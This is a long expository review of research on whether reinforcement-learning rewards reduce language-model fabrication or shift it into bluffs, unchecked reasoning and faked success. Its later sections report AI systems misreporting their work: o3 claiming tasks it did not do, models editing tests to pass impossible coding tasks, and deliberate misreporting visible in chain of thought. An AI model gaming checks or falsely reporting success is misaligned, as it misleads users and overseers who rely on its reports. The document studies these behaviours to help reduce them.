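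A biography may contain 20 true claims and 10 false ones, so it is hard to classify as right, wrong or abstaining. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) gives such a text a single score. For each training prompt, a program collects web pages on the subject. The model writes an answer, a search step selects the most relevant passages, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the answer contradicts them. The reward is 1 if it finds no contradictions and 0 otherwise.

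An "I don't know" contradicts nothing, so it also scores 1. In the group with two right answers, five wrong ones and one abstention, the average would be 0.375, and the right answers and the abstention would each have an advantage of +0.625. The reward therefore doesn't favor a right answer over an abstention. To preserve the original model's right answers, Chen and colleagues rely on a penalty for departing from that model. They also rely on its existing ability to express uncertainty.

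They tested the method on Qwen3-8B, which had already been trained to reason. The table shows the average share of false or unsupported claims in long texts, the average share of wrong answers to short questions, and a general helpfulness score from another model.

| Training | Unsupported claims, long texts (%) | Wrong short answers (%) | Helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9 | 60.6 | 54.7 |
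| SFT on the most factual of eight answers | 60.9 | 60.2 | 55.7 |
| DPO on pairs of more and less factual answers | 53.4 | 57.2 | 53.0 |
| RL with a model's rating of overall quality | 65.4 | 58.4 | 55.0 |
| RL with the share of supported claims | 40.6 | 42.3 | 42.2 |
| RL with the all-or-nothing check | 37.5 | 27.6 | 53.9 |

The all-or-nothing reward cut unsupported claims in long texts by 39.3%. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) hardly helped, even though its examples were the model's own most factual answers. DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, helped more than SFT but much less than the two rewards based on documents. When the reward was a general rating of quality, the model still trained on its own text but made more unsupported claims than before. In this comparison, training on the model's own text wasn't enough without a check against sources.

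Rewarding the model for the share of its claims that were supported also reduced fabrication, but its answers became less helpful. Chen and colleagues found that this reward encouraged vague, obviously true statements and irrelevant facts, both of which raise that share.

Their model's biographies shrank from an average of 30.0 claims to 13.6, but the number of correct claims hardly changed (8.8 before training and 8.6 after), so nearly all the lost claims were unsupported. On PopQA, a set of short questions that includes many obscure facts, the model abstained 55.2% of the time, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 22.3% to 40.2%. When told always to guess, it got as many right as before training. Training had therefore made it better at choosing when to state facts, without making it forget them.

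This result depends on the penalty for departing from the original model. When the penalty was too weak, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers that earned the reward easily. An all-or-nothing reward favors short answers. If each claim has an independent 95% chance of being right, an answer with 5 claims is entirely right 77% of the time, and one with 20 claims only 36% of the time.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, found a greater loss of detail. They also gave long answers a point only if every claim was supported, but they subtracted up to 0.2 for saying too little and removed the penalty for departing from the original model. They trained Qwen3-4B and a 7B model from Xiaomi. For short questions, a right answer earned 1, abstaining earned 0.1 and a wrong answer earned 0. Qwen3-4B's wrong answers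 fell from 65.9% to 28.9% on TriviaQA and from 70.6% to 13.0% on SimpleQA.

For long answers, the loss depended on how reliable the model had been before. The table shows the average number of claims multiplied by the share that were right.

| Test for Qwen3-4B | Right claims, before → after | Wrong claims, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies (FactScore) | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| Open factual questions (LongFact) | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
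| Questions about a supplied text (FACTS Grounding) | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |

In biographies, where most of the model's claims had been wrong, training removed about ten wrong claims per answer and added one right one. On LongFact, where about 90% of its claims were already right, training removed two wrong claims per answer but also six right ones, so accuracy improved there mainly because the model said less. These tests also count a response with no claims as entirely correct. Human reviewers found that the trained Qwen3-4B declined about 30% of the FactScore questions.

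Models also learn caution more easily than facts. The Xiaomi model's wrong answers on TriviaQA fell steeply in the first 40 training steps, while its right answers rose only slightly. Its accuracy improved clearly only after the rate of wrong answers had levelled off.

### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can also give its best guess and say how likely it is to be right. A guess that the model labels as having a 10% chance of being right isn't a confident statement, so it isn't a fabrication even if it is false. The difficulty is getting the model to state the right number. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty based on the Brier score, a standard measure of the accuracy of forecasts. The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. Its reward is 1 − (1 − *q*)² if the answer is right and −*q*² if it is wrong. If the answer has a probability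 *p* of being right, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \;=\; p \;-\; p(1-q)^2 \;-\; (1-p)\,q^2$$

The derivative with respect to *q* is 2(*p* − *q*), so the expected reward is highest at *q* = *p*. If a model has a 30% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.09 when it gives a confidence of 30%, and −0.27 when it gives 90%. At *q* = *p* the expected reward is *p*², which increases with *p*, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

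Not every penalty for miscalibration has this second property. With a logarithmic penalty, a model that reports its true chance of being right, *p*, has an expected reward of *p* + *p* ln *p* + (1 − *p*) ln(1 − *p*). This is negative for any *p* between 0 and about 0.65, while an answer that is certain to be wrong, given with zero confidence, scores 0. A model with an even chance of being right would therefore do better to give an answer it knows is wrong and report zero confidence.

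Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each with eight paragraphs. They had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer from two thirds of the examples. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, science, common sense and maths. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and the share of its answers that were right.

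| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other sets | Calibration error, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On datasets outside the training domain, rewarding correctness alone made calibration worse, while adding the penalty roughly halved the original calibration error without reducing accuracy. A separate model trained only to judge whether answers were right did slightly worse than the model trained with the penalty, with an error of 0.24. Changing the reward helped more than prompting. Asking the model trained only for correctness to analyse its uncertainty reduced its error on these datasets from 0.46 to 0.39, while the model trained with the penalty had an error of 0.26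 even without that analysis.

An error of 0.21 is still large, since it means stated confidence and actual accuracy differed by 21 percentage points on average. The model was also still overconfident on unfamiliar questions, where its confidences in incompatible answers from separate attempts often added up to more than 100%.

GRPO itself can cause overconfidence. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) trained models to predict the probability of uncertain events and rewarded them according to what happened. In one experiment, Qwen3-4B predicted whether switching down a gene would strongly affect a cell, and the researchers checked its predictions against real laboratory results. The calibration error was 0.29 under standard GRPO and 0.04 when they stopped dividing by the standard deviation. Two other common algorithms also had errors of about 0.04, and all four methods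 were about equally accurate.

For example, suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening and a model's predictions in one group are 70%, 80% and 90%. Under the Brier penalty, the 90% prediction scores 0.037 above the group's average if the event happens and 0.163 below it if not. Its expected advantage is −0.023, so training should make that prediction less likely. But the three scores are closer together when the event happens, with a standard deviation of 0.033 instead of 0.131. Dividing by these standard deviations turns the advantages into +1.11 and −1.25 and the expected advantage into +0.40, so training reinforces the overconfident prediction. Bereket and Leskovec trained with a logarithmic reward, but their calculations show the same bias with the Brier score. Leaving out the division removes this bias, and many developers already do so for other reasons.

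Having a model state its confidence can also keep it from learning to abstain on every question. Che and colleagues propose that the model should answer every question during training and report a confidence, and that developers should turn low-confidence answers into abstentions only when people use the model. Because the model can't abstain during training, it can't get stuck doing so. They also recommend giving correctness more weight than calibration. With equal weights, the expected reward at accuracy *p* is *p*², which is almost flat near zero, so a model gains very little by raising its accuracy on a hard question from 2% to 4%.

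When correctness counted double, the share of questions on which the 1.5B model's confidence cleared the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The researchers read the confidence from the model's internal state with a simple trained classifier, so they haven't shown that the model would state it equally well in words. Arora and colleagues also compared their method with the reward Damani's group used, adding a confidence threshold below which the model abstained. Arora's method gave more right answers for a given error rate, so directly training a model to abstain can still work better if the training objective prevents collapse.

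Together, these experiments show that reinforcement learning can substantially reduce fabrication when the model's output can be checked against a reference answer, a reliable source or an observed outcome, and when the reward for abstaining differs from the reward for a wrong answer.

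## The case that fabrication moves to claims no checker can test

Most answers contain claims that no checker examines, and some claims can't be checked at all. For example, no number of passed tests proves that a program has no bugs, though a single failure proves that it has one. If training rewards the claim "this program is correct" without proof, a model can earn the reward even when the claim is false. Never rewarding the claim would leave the model no reason to make it even when it is true. Grounded rewards might therefore reduce fabrication in the claims they cover and increase it in the rest.

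### Paying for an unproved claim

Bottman and Oblomkov based an experiment on the program example. A model reads a specification and a short Python function and judges whether the function is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give a counterexample, an input on which the function goes wrong, or it can answer "correct" without justification. One function should return the *n*th term of an arithmetic progression, but it subtracts 2 from *n* instead of 1. One counterexample is a first term of 1, a step of 2 and *n* = 5, for which the function returns 7 instead of 9. Before reinforcement learning, the most likely answer from a model with 3 billion parameters was "correct" for this function, but three of its eight sampled answers contained a valid counterexample.

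The reward is *b* for "correct", *r* for a valid counterexample and 0 for anything else. On a buggy program, "correct" is a bluff that always earns *b*. An attempt at a counterexample earns *r* with probability *p*, the model's success rate. If *k* of the *n* answers in a GRPO group are bluffs and the rest are attempts, subtracting the group's average reward gives these expected advantages:

$$A_{\text{bluff}} = \frac{n-k}{n}\,(b - pr) \qquad\qquad A_{\text{attempt}} = \frac{k}{n}\,(pr - b)$$

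Training therefore favors honest attempts when

$$p\,r > b$$

The 3B model's success rate was 0.735, so if the reward for a bluff, *b*, is 1, the reward for a successful attempt, *r*, must be above about 1.36 for attempts to do better. If both rewards are 1, then in a group of four bluffs and four attempts, each bluff has an expected advantage of +0.13 and each attempt −0.13. Raising *r* to 1.5 gives each attempt an expected advantage of +0.05. With equal rewards, even a model that finds 99% of bugs does better by bluffing. The trade-off resembles the one between answering and abstaining, but here the safe option is a false claim.

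Setting *b* to zero removes the bluff, but it also removes the reward for recognising a correct program. All answers about correct programs then score 0, so only buggy programs affect training. Bottman and Oblomkov tested nearly the same thing by training the model only on buggy programs. Within 30 steps, the model called every buggy program buggy, but the share of correct programs it called correct had fallen from 80% to zero.

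### The pull of correct programs

The condition *pr* > *b* applies to buggy programs, but in the main experiments half the programs were correct. On those, "correct" is the right answer and always earns *b*, while "buggy" earns nothing. Training on them makes the model more likely to say "correct", and because the same parameters produce every verdict, this carries over to buggy programs. Bottman and Oblomkov show that, to a first approximation, a training step makes the model more honest about buggy programs only if

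$$\frac{p\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa, \qquad \kappa = s\,\frac{W_o}{W_t}$$

Here $W_o$ and $W_t$ measure how undecided the model is about correct and buggy programs, respectively. Each program adds *h*(1 − *h*), where *h* is the probability that the model calls it buggy. The factor *s* measures how far an update on a correct program shifts the verdict on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy program. In this formula, *p* is a success rate that gives more weight to programs on which the model is undecided. For the 3B model, κ was about 0.9 at the start. With *p* as the ordinary success rate instead, *pr*/*b* had to be above about 2.1 for honesty to rise from the first step.

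This pull fades during training because correct programs stop affecting it once the model calls them correct in all eight answers of a group. If the model still attempts some counterexamples at that point, the outcome depends on whether *pr* is greater than *b*. The table shows the 3B model's results in percent.

| *pr*/*b* | Buggy programs it called buggy, step 10 | Buggy programs it called buggy, end | Correct programs it called correct, end |
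|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 66 | 80 |
| 0.80 | 20 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.95 | 22 | 0 | 100 |
| 1.25 | 26 | 39 | 97 |
| 2.00 | 51 | 74 | 79 |
| 3.00 | 87 | 93 | 45 |
| 1.25, buggy programs only | 92 | 100 | 0 |

At ratios below 1, the model ended up calling every program correct. At a ratio of 1.25, it had stopped finding bugs by step 30 but was improving again when training ended at step 100. Its bug-finding did not dip this way when the training set contained no correct programs.

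The last column shows that rewarding honesty too heavily also does harm. Updates on buggy programs carry over to correct ones, and Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that above a ratio of about 2.2 the model would start calling correct programs buggy. At a ratio of 3, it recognised only 45% of correct programs by the end, and a second model, Phi-3.5-mini, recognised 52%. Almost no ratio therefore makes these models more honest from the start without also making them reject correct programs. Bottman and Oblomkov cite a similar side effect in work by Cheng and colleagues, who trained a model to stop agreeing with false mathematical claims. The share of true statements it called false rose from 38.5% to 51.5%.

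### A checker compared with a lottery

A reward that favors bluffing at the start of training may not favor it later, because the model may get better at honest attempts. To test this, Bottman and Oblomkov used logic puzzles in which a model receives some facts, some rules and a goal, and says whether the goal follows. A proof shows that it does, and a complete list of everything that follows can show that it doesn't. The researchers deliberately rewarded the claim that the goal follows even without a valid proof, so this claim stood in for "correct". They measured honesty by how often the model correctly identified goals that don't follow.

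One experiment compared a real checker with a lottery that rewarded attempts at random. The chance of winning the lottery equaled the model's initial success rate, so both rewards had the same expected value at the start. At *pr*/*b* = 0.95, just below the threshold, honesty initially fell with both rewards. It recovered to between 68% and 85% after 160 steps in all four runs with the checker, but ended at 1% or less in all four runs with the lottery.

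The difference arose because the checker rewarded only valid attempts, which raised the model's success rate from 0.77 to about 0.87, high enough for honest attempts to earn more reward than bluffs. The lottery rewarded valid and invalid attempts equally often, so the model gained nothing by improving. In nine matched pairs of runs that started below the threshold, the model stayed honest in five of the runs with a checker and in none with a lottery.

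The model has to improve before it stops attempting the puzzles. At a ratio of 0.80, bluffs crowded out attempts in every run, even with a checker. On harder puzzles at a ratio of 0.92, three runs with a checker fell to between 4% and 15% honesty and ended at 20% to 47%. Bottman and Oblomkov had recorded a prediction beforehand, giving each run a 4% to 13% chance of recovering to at least 60% honesty.

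These results suggest giving large rewards for honest attempts first and reducing them once the model has improved. One run on the easier puzzles used a ratio of 3 for 100 steps and then 0.95, and honesty stayed between 89% and 99%. In models trained at 0.95 from the start, honesty had dropped to between 6% and 48% before recovering. For the harder puzzles, the researchers first rewarded only answers with valid proofs or lists, which raised the success rate from 0.66 to 0.77. They then switched to the rewards at which the three earlier runs had failed to recover. Honesty stayed at or above 67% in all three new runs.

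### What the collapsed models still represent

A model that calls every program correct may have lost the ability to recognise bugs, or it may have stopped reporting them. Bottman and Oblomkov investigated this on the easier puzzles. They trained a probe on the model's activations before reinforcement learning, then applied it unchanged to ten models whose honesty had collapsed. Given one puzzle whose goal followed and one whose goal didn't, the probe ranked them correctly 92% to 99% of the time.

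The collapse did shift the activations. At its original cutoff, the probe labeled 55% to 98% of the goals that didn't follow as goals that did, similar to the models' own answers after the collapse. But the two kinds of puzzle were still easy to tell apart in the activations, as answerable and unanswerable questions were after Shi and colleagues' supervised fine-tuning.

By the standard in the survey by Yu, Li and colleagues, this is closer to deception than the three invented birthdays were, because the model still held the right information and its answers changed with the rewards. But the probe shows only that a researcher can extract the information, not that the model uses it when it answers. A simple shift towards the verdict that earns more reward would produce the same result without any goal of concealment.

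The models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters and trained for at most 200 steps, mostly on synthetic puzzles. Each code setting was run only once, and near the threshold, runs that differed only in their random seed could end differently. The researchers also trained without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which they calculate would move the threshold.

The code reward is also harsher than a normal one, because it never tests a program that the model calls correct. If tests caught 80% of the bugs and the model couldn't predict which ones they would miss, a bluff would earn 0.2 on average with *b* = 1, and *r* would need to be only about 0.27. The model would have the strongest incentive to bluff about bugs it could expect the tests to miss.

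### Problems with no answer

Some claims may also go unrewarded because nobody thought to include them in the reward. In most maths training every problem has a solution, so a model is never rewarded for saying that a problem can't be solved. Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured the effect on four open models from 2024. They trained the models on about 40,000 competition problems, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Every question included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer.

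They then tested the models on problems with missing or contradictory information. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of the unanswerable problems in one human-written set before training, but only 8% afterwards. One problem asked which number someone had erased from a set of consecutive whole numbers, given the average of the rest. The researchers had deleted the statement that the set began with 1. With the numbers 1 to 69, the answer would be 7, but a model invented the premise that the set contained 18 numbers and correctly calculated 37 from it.

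Song and colleagues next replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, which another model, o3-mini, had made by rewriting ordinary problems. Only "I don't know" earned the reward on the unanswerable problems. The table shows percentages after standard training and after training with the 10% mixture.

| Model | Declined unanswerable maths | Declined unanswerable factual questions | Right answers, grade-school maths | Right answers, AMC competition |
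|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |

For the three larger models, the repair worked well and carried over from mathematics to factual questions. It lowered accuracy by at most five percentage points on most maths tests and by up to ten on the AMC problems. The small model hardly learned to decline until unanswerable problems made up 30% of its training set. Larger shares also reduced accuracy on answerable problems more. With a 50% mixture, Qwen2.5-7B's average on these problems fell from about 55% to 45%. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a later method that uses the same dataset with roughly 30% unanswerable questions.

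The factual questions were ones nobody could answer, such as where all aliens are located, rather than ordinary questions whose answers the model hadn't learned. The instruction to say "I don't know" may also matter a lot. Wang and colleagues included it in half of their training prompts, and when they removed it for the test, their model's accuracy on unanswerable questions dropped to zero.

The loss of abstention extends beyond these four models. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 datasets and found that fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics and science, which developers had trained the reasoning models on.

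### Unchecked steps in the reasoning

When a reward depends only on the final answer, everything the model writes before it is unchecked. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen2.5 model on 40 kinds of puzzle. They cut its reasoning short at different points to see how much the answer depended on it, and this dependence fell during training on 19 of the 40 kinds. They also asked another model to find the answer from the reasoning alone, and the reasoning became less useful for this on 17 of them.

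On some tasks, the reasoning shrank to vague plans while accuracy rose. On tasks where the reasoning had little effect on the answer and helped the other model little, training without any reasoning improved accuracy about as much. This result shows that the reward has little control over unchecked text. It doesn't show that the text becomes false, because a vague plan isn't a fabrication.

Other evidence suggests that unchecked steps can stay mostly true. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) describes a model trained on logic problems with a reward for the final answer alone. In 1,768 solutions with correct answers, it made about 89,000 statements, and 94.6% of them followed logically from the problem. The figure was 98.2% for a model trained to imitate correct proofs. The reward-trained model therefore made an average of two to three unsupported statements per solution, compared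 with about one at the imitator's rate.

The difference between these logic problems and the bluffs about programs probably lies in how the unchecked claim affects the reward. A false step in a long deduction usually leads to a wrong answer, so checking the answer also discourages false steps. If the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning, the reward does not discourage errors in it. And if the unchecked claim itself earns the reward, as "correct" did, training favors making it whether or not it is true.

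### Errors that people miss

Users also check a model's claims, and they find some errors much more easily than others. Anyone looking at a picture can see the mistake if a model describes a cloudy sky as clear, but the picture may not easily show whether a boat is wooden. In *More Powerful, Less Verifiable?*, Pang, Ye and colleagues (2026) tested whether training for accuracy changes which kind of error remains. They used DAPO, a variant of GRPO, to train LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B, a model that answers questions about images.

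Accuracy on their test rose from 60.7% to 77.3%. The researchers then had each version of the model describe the same images and selected 100 sentences containing an error from each version. Ten participants judged whether sentences matched their images, without knowing which version had written them. They detected 70% of the original model's errors but only 60% of the errors it made after training, which they also took slightly longer to judge.

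Pang and colleagues also trained a version with larger penalties for errors that people find hard to detect. To set the penalties, they had 65 volunteers judge image descriptions, five per item. An item that only one of the five judged correctly carried four times the penalty of an item that four judged correctly. This version reached 79.0% accuracy, and the participants detected 77.2% of its errors.

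Training may have removed obvious errors faster than subtle ones, so the drop in detection from 70% to 60% doesn't mean that the model learned to hide its errors. It is also unclear whether people would miss more errors in total. On the researchers' own test, the error rate fell from 39.3% to 22.7%. If people missed 30% of errors before training and 40% after, undetected errors would fall from about 12% of answers to 9%. But on a separate test of image descriptions, the share that mentioned an object not in the picture barely changed, from 29.6% to 28.8%. With the same detection rates, undetected errors would rise from about 9% of descriptions to 12%. Both calculations are rough, because the detection rates were measured on different sentences. The ten-point drop could also be partly due to chance, because the study used only ten participants, 100 sentences per version and one model.

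### Are these faults of particular rewards?

A defender of grounded rewards can reply that small changes repaired every one of these failures. Better rewards kept the code model from bluffing, training on a few thousand unanswerable problems taught larger models to decline to answer, and heavier penalties made the remaining errors in image descriptions easier to detect. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues also restored useful reasoning with a little supervised fine-tuning beforehand or an additional reward. This is a strong reply to the claim that reinforcement learning inevitably produces bluffing, because none of the repairs required a new kind of training.

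But the repairs to the code, maths and image rewards all used information that the original reward lacked. To choose the reward values for code, the developers had to know how often the model could expose real bugs, which they measured on programs they had broken themselves. For the maths reward, Song and colleagues needed problems they knew were unanswerable. Two of them reviewed a sample of the problems o3-mini had rewritten and found about 13% unsuitable. For the image reward, Pang and colleagues needed the volunteers' judgments.

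Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that a developer can't in general do without such information. Suppose a checker accepts 100 answers. All 100 may be right, or 30 may be wrong in ways the checker can't detect. The rewards are the same in both cases, so the whole training record is the same, and no monitor that uses only this record can distinguish them. For the same reason, no adjustment based on the record alone can guarantee fewer accepted errors without risking fewer right answers.

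The reward can also rise while fewer answers are right. If a checker accepts 60% of answers and 10% of those are wrong, 54% of all answers are right. If training raises acceptance to 80% but 40% of the accepted answers are now wrong, only 48% of all answers are right.

These worst-case results allow any accepted answer to be wrong, whereas a developer usually has some idea of which answers to suspect. As a remedy, Moya and colleagues propose auditing some of the accepted answers for correctness and using the results to adjust training. In their experiments, including one with a language model, partial auditing reduced accepted errors and increased the number of right answers.

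The reply therefore holds when someone can find out whether at least a sample of the unchecked claims are true. For plainly unanswerable questions, rewarding "I don't know" may be enough. The reward is harder to repair for a claim such as "this large program has no bugs". That claim is either true or false, and it matters to the user, but an auditor may be no better able to settle it than the original checker.

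## The case that models learn to fake success

A checker can test something real and still reward a false claim. Suppose a developer asks a model to fix a bug and rewards it if the program's tests pass. The model can fix the bug, or it can write code that gives the right output only for the inputs in the tests. In both cases the tests pass and the model reports that it has fixed the bug. In the second case the report is a fabrication, and the reward makes such reports more likely.

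This differs from the bluffs Bottman and Oblomkov studied, where calling a program correct earned the reward without any test. Here the model has to produce something that passes, but it can pass without doing the work the test was meant to measure. If imitation training doesn't lead to such reports, outcome rewards may add a new kind of fabrication while removing an old one.

### Real references for the wrong claims

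References are a simple case because a program can look them up. Rewarding references that exist should discourage invented ones. But a model may cite a real paper that has nothing to do with its claim, and readers will still assume that the paper supports it.

Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, a student project at Stanford, used GRPO to train Llama 3.1 8B with such a reward. The model answered medical questions with a list of references, and a program searched for each one in two scholarly indexes. The reward was

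$$R = \frac{N_{\text{valid}} - 2N_{\text{invalid}}}{N} - 0.1\,\frac{k}{|S|}$$

where *N* is the number of references, $N_{\text{valid}}$ and $N_{\text{invalid}}$ are the numbers that the program found and didn't find, and *k* is the number of sentences without a citation out of |*S*| in the answer. An answer with no references scored −1.

This formula doesn't depend on what the cited papers found. If a model gives one reference, which has a probability *p* of existing as cited, the expected reward is *p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 2, leaving out the small last term. If someone asks how cannabidiol affects liver enzymes, the model may vaguely remember a relevant study and have a 30% chance of citing it correctly, for an expected reward of −1.1. It may have a 90% chance of correctly citing a famous paper on cannabidiol and epilepsy, for an expected reward of 0.7. Training would then favor citing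 the famous paper, although that paper doesn't support the answer.

After training on questions about COVID, the model answered 40 other medical questions four times each. The share of references that the program couldn't find fell from 85.5% to 76.7%, and the number it found rose from 168 to 287. But the answers also contained slightly more references after training, so the number it couldn't find fell only from about 6.2 to 5.9 per answer. A 70-billion-parameter model from the same family did better without this training, at 68.5%.

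After training, the share of the model's references that included a DOI, a paper's permanent identifier, also fell from 54% to 14%. A DOI that leads to a different paper counts against a reference, so leaving it out is safer. Goyal considers this more careful citing, but it also removes the quickest way for a reader to check the reference.

Goyal looked for several kinds of gaming, such as reusing the same references for every question, and found none. These checks didn't measure whether the references supported the claims. On the cannabidiol question, the original model had cited a study of liver enzymes, while the trained one cited better-known papers on anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. This looks like the drift the formula would encourage. However, the reward fell more on this question than on any other, so citing off-topic papers didn't raise it. With one example, 40 test questions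 and one random seed, the project shows that such a reward can modestly increase the share of real references, but it doesn't establish that models learn to attach real papers to unsupported claims.

### Work that never happened

There is better evidence of false reports from OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model released in April 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for o3's successor, reports that o3 sometimes claimed to have taken actions or completed tasks when it hadn't. It also invented past experiences. OpenAI calls this deception, which it defines as misrepresenting the model's reasoning or actions. The definition doesn't require evidence that the model intended to conceal anything.

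In one test, OpenAI removed the images from a set of questions about images, so a model should say that there is nothing to look at. In a coding test, each task had an obstacle that the model couldn't remove, such as missing network access. In a browsing test, the tools didn't work. The table shows the percentage of responses that OpenAI classified as deceptive.

| Test | o3 | GPT-5 (reasoning version) |
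|---|---|---|
| Missing images | 87 | 9 |
| Broken browsing tools | 61 | 11 |
| Coding tasks with an obstacle | 47 | 17 |

A chart OpenAI showed at the GPT-5 launch gave o3's result on missing images as 86.7%. It also gave GPT-5's coding figure as 50%, slightly worse than o3's, but PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* pointed out that o3's bar was about three times as high as GPT-5's. Those heights fit the 17% in the system card.

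OpenAI says that models may learn during reinforcement learning to be overconfident, cheat or trick fallible graders, because doing so successfully earns a high reward. For example, suppose a model makes eight attempts at a coding task that can't be completed. It falsely claims success six times and admits failure twice, and the grader accepts two of the false claims. If an accepted claim earns a reward of 1 and anything else earns 0, the average reward across the eight attempts is 0.25. Relative to that average, each accepted false claim has an advantage of +0.75, and each honest admission has −0.25.

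A penalty for rejected claims would help only if the grader rejects false claims often enough. If an admission scores 0 and a rejected claim loses points, the correctness threshold from Kalai and colleagues applies to the chance that the grader accepts a claim, not the chance that the claim is right. These chances are the same for a question with a reliable reference answer, but they can differ greatly for a long report on a coding task. With a penalty of 1, a model that has no chance of completing the task does better by claiming success if the grader accepts more than half of such claims.

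Imitation could also produce false reports of success. Programmers usually write "I ran the tests and they all pass" after running the tests. A model that copies them can learn to write the sentence without running anything, just as it can learn to give a birthday it doesn't know. OpenAI also mentions deceptive text in the pretraining data as a possible source. It compared two finished models, so the comparison doesn't show how often either would have made such reports before reinforcement learning.

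A post by Halstead and Westover on o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model from OpenAI, helps distinguish these explanations. They asked the model for the result of some code and told it to carry out the algorithm exactly as written. When such a request was too difficult, the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) often showed that it was misreporting on purpose. We wouldn't expect to see this reasoning if the model had only been continuing its answer in a familiar way. Halstead and Westover suggest that the behavior could follow from how OpenAI trained the model to reason about written rules, but also propose other explanations and experiments to test them. They chose this type of request because it often led to deception, so their examples don't show how common deception is.

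### Tests that no honest solution can pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures cheating more directly, using coding tasks whose tests contradict their descriptions. One task asks for a function that counts the numbers in a range that are divisible by *k* and have as many even digits as odd ones. Between 10 and 20, with *k* = 3, there are two such numbers, 12 and 18, but the researchers changed the test to require the answer 3. They told models to follow the description and not to modify the tests, so a model could pass only by breaking its instructions.

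The researchers took self-contained programming problems from LiveCodeBench and bugs in real software projects from SWE-bench. In one version of the tasks, they changed a single expected value in the tests, and in the other, they added a test that contradicted an existing one. For SWE-bench, they discarded any changed task that the original solution or an empty one could still pass.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with a changed value and 54% of those with contradictory tests. It passed only 2.9% of the LiveCodeBench tasks with a changed value. Claude Opus 4.1 passed half of the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, and o3 passed 49%. Claude models mostly cheated by editing the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods.

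A pass on this benchmark isn't necessarily a false report, because a model could satisfy the wrong test and tell the user that the test contradicts the description. Zhong and colleagues count passes, not what the models wrote about them. But during training, a program that checks only the test results would reward the cheating solution just as it would a real one.

The instructions greatly affected how often models cheated on the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests. GPT-5 and o3 cheated more than 85% of the time when told only to implement the function as described and leave the tests alone. When told to stop and explain any flawed test, GPT-5 cheated 1% of the time and o3 33%. Wording mattered less on the larger SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5 cheated on 66% of the contradictory tasks with looser instructions and 54% with strict ones.

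Models also cheated less when they could give up. Zhong and colleagues normally allowed them up to ten submissions, with feedback on each failed test. When the models could end a task by asking for human help, GPT-5's cheating rate on the contradictory SWE-bench tasks fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. For OpenAI's models, most of the cheating depended on having no accepted way to report failure. Giving "I don't know" no credit has a similar effect, although here the researchers changed the options at test time, not the reward during training.

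Hiding the tests reduced successful cheating to nearly zero, but it also made models worse at the original tasks, because they could no longer use the tests to improve their code. Letting models read but not edit the tests restored their performance and prevented the simplest kind of cheating, but not every kind.

Having another model review the work is also only a partial solution. Such reviewers caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. If a developer used such a reviewer to decide when to withhold rewards, many false solutions to realistic tasks like those in SWE-bench would still be rewarded.

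None of these results isolates the effect of reinforcement learning. More capable models generally cheated more on SWE-bench, and GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, cheated so rarely on the contradictory tasks that there were only 13 examples to classify. That fits the idea that training for reasoning teaches models to cheat, but GPT-4.1 may have been less able to find a way to pass. The newer Claude models in the study cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, so cheating doesn't simply grow with capability.

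### Rewarding an admission of failure

Developers can change the reward so that an honest report of failure scores better than a false claim of success. For GPT-5, OpenAI created training tasks that were partly or entirely impossible. It disabled tools or made them return errors, removed content that a request referred to, and gave the model coding tasks with obstacles it couldn't overcome. It rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't complete the tasks.

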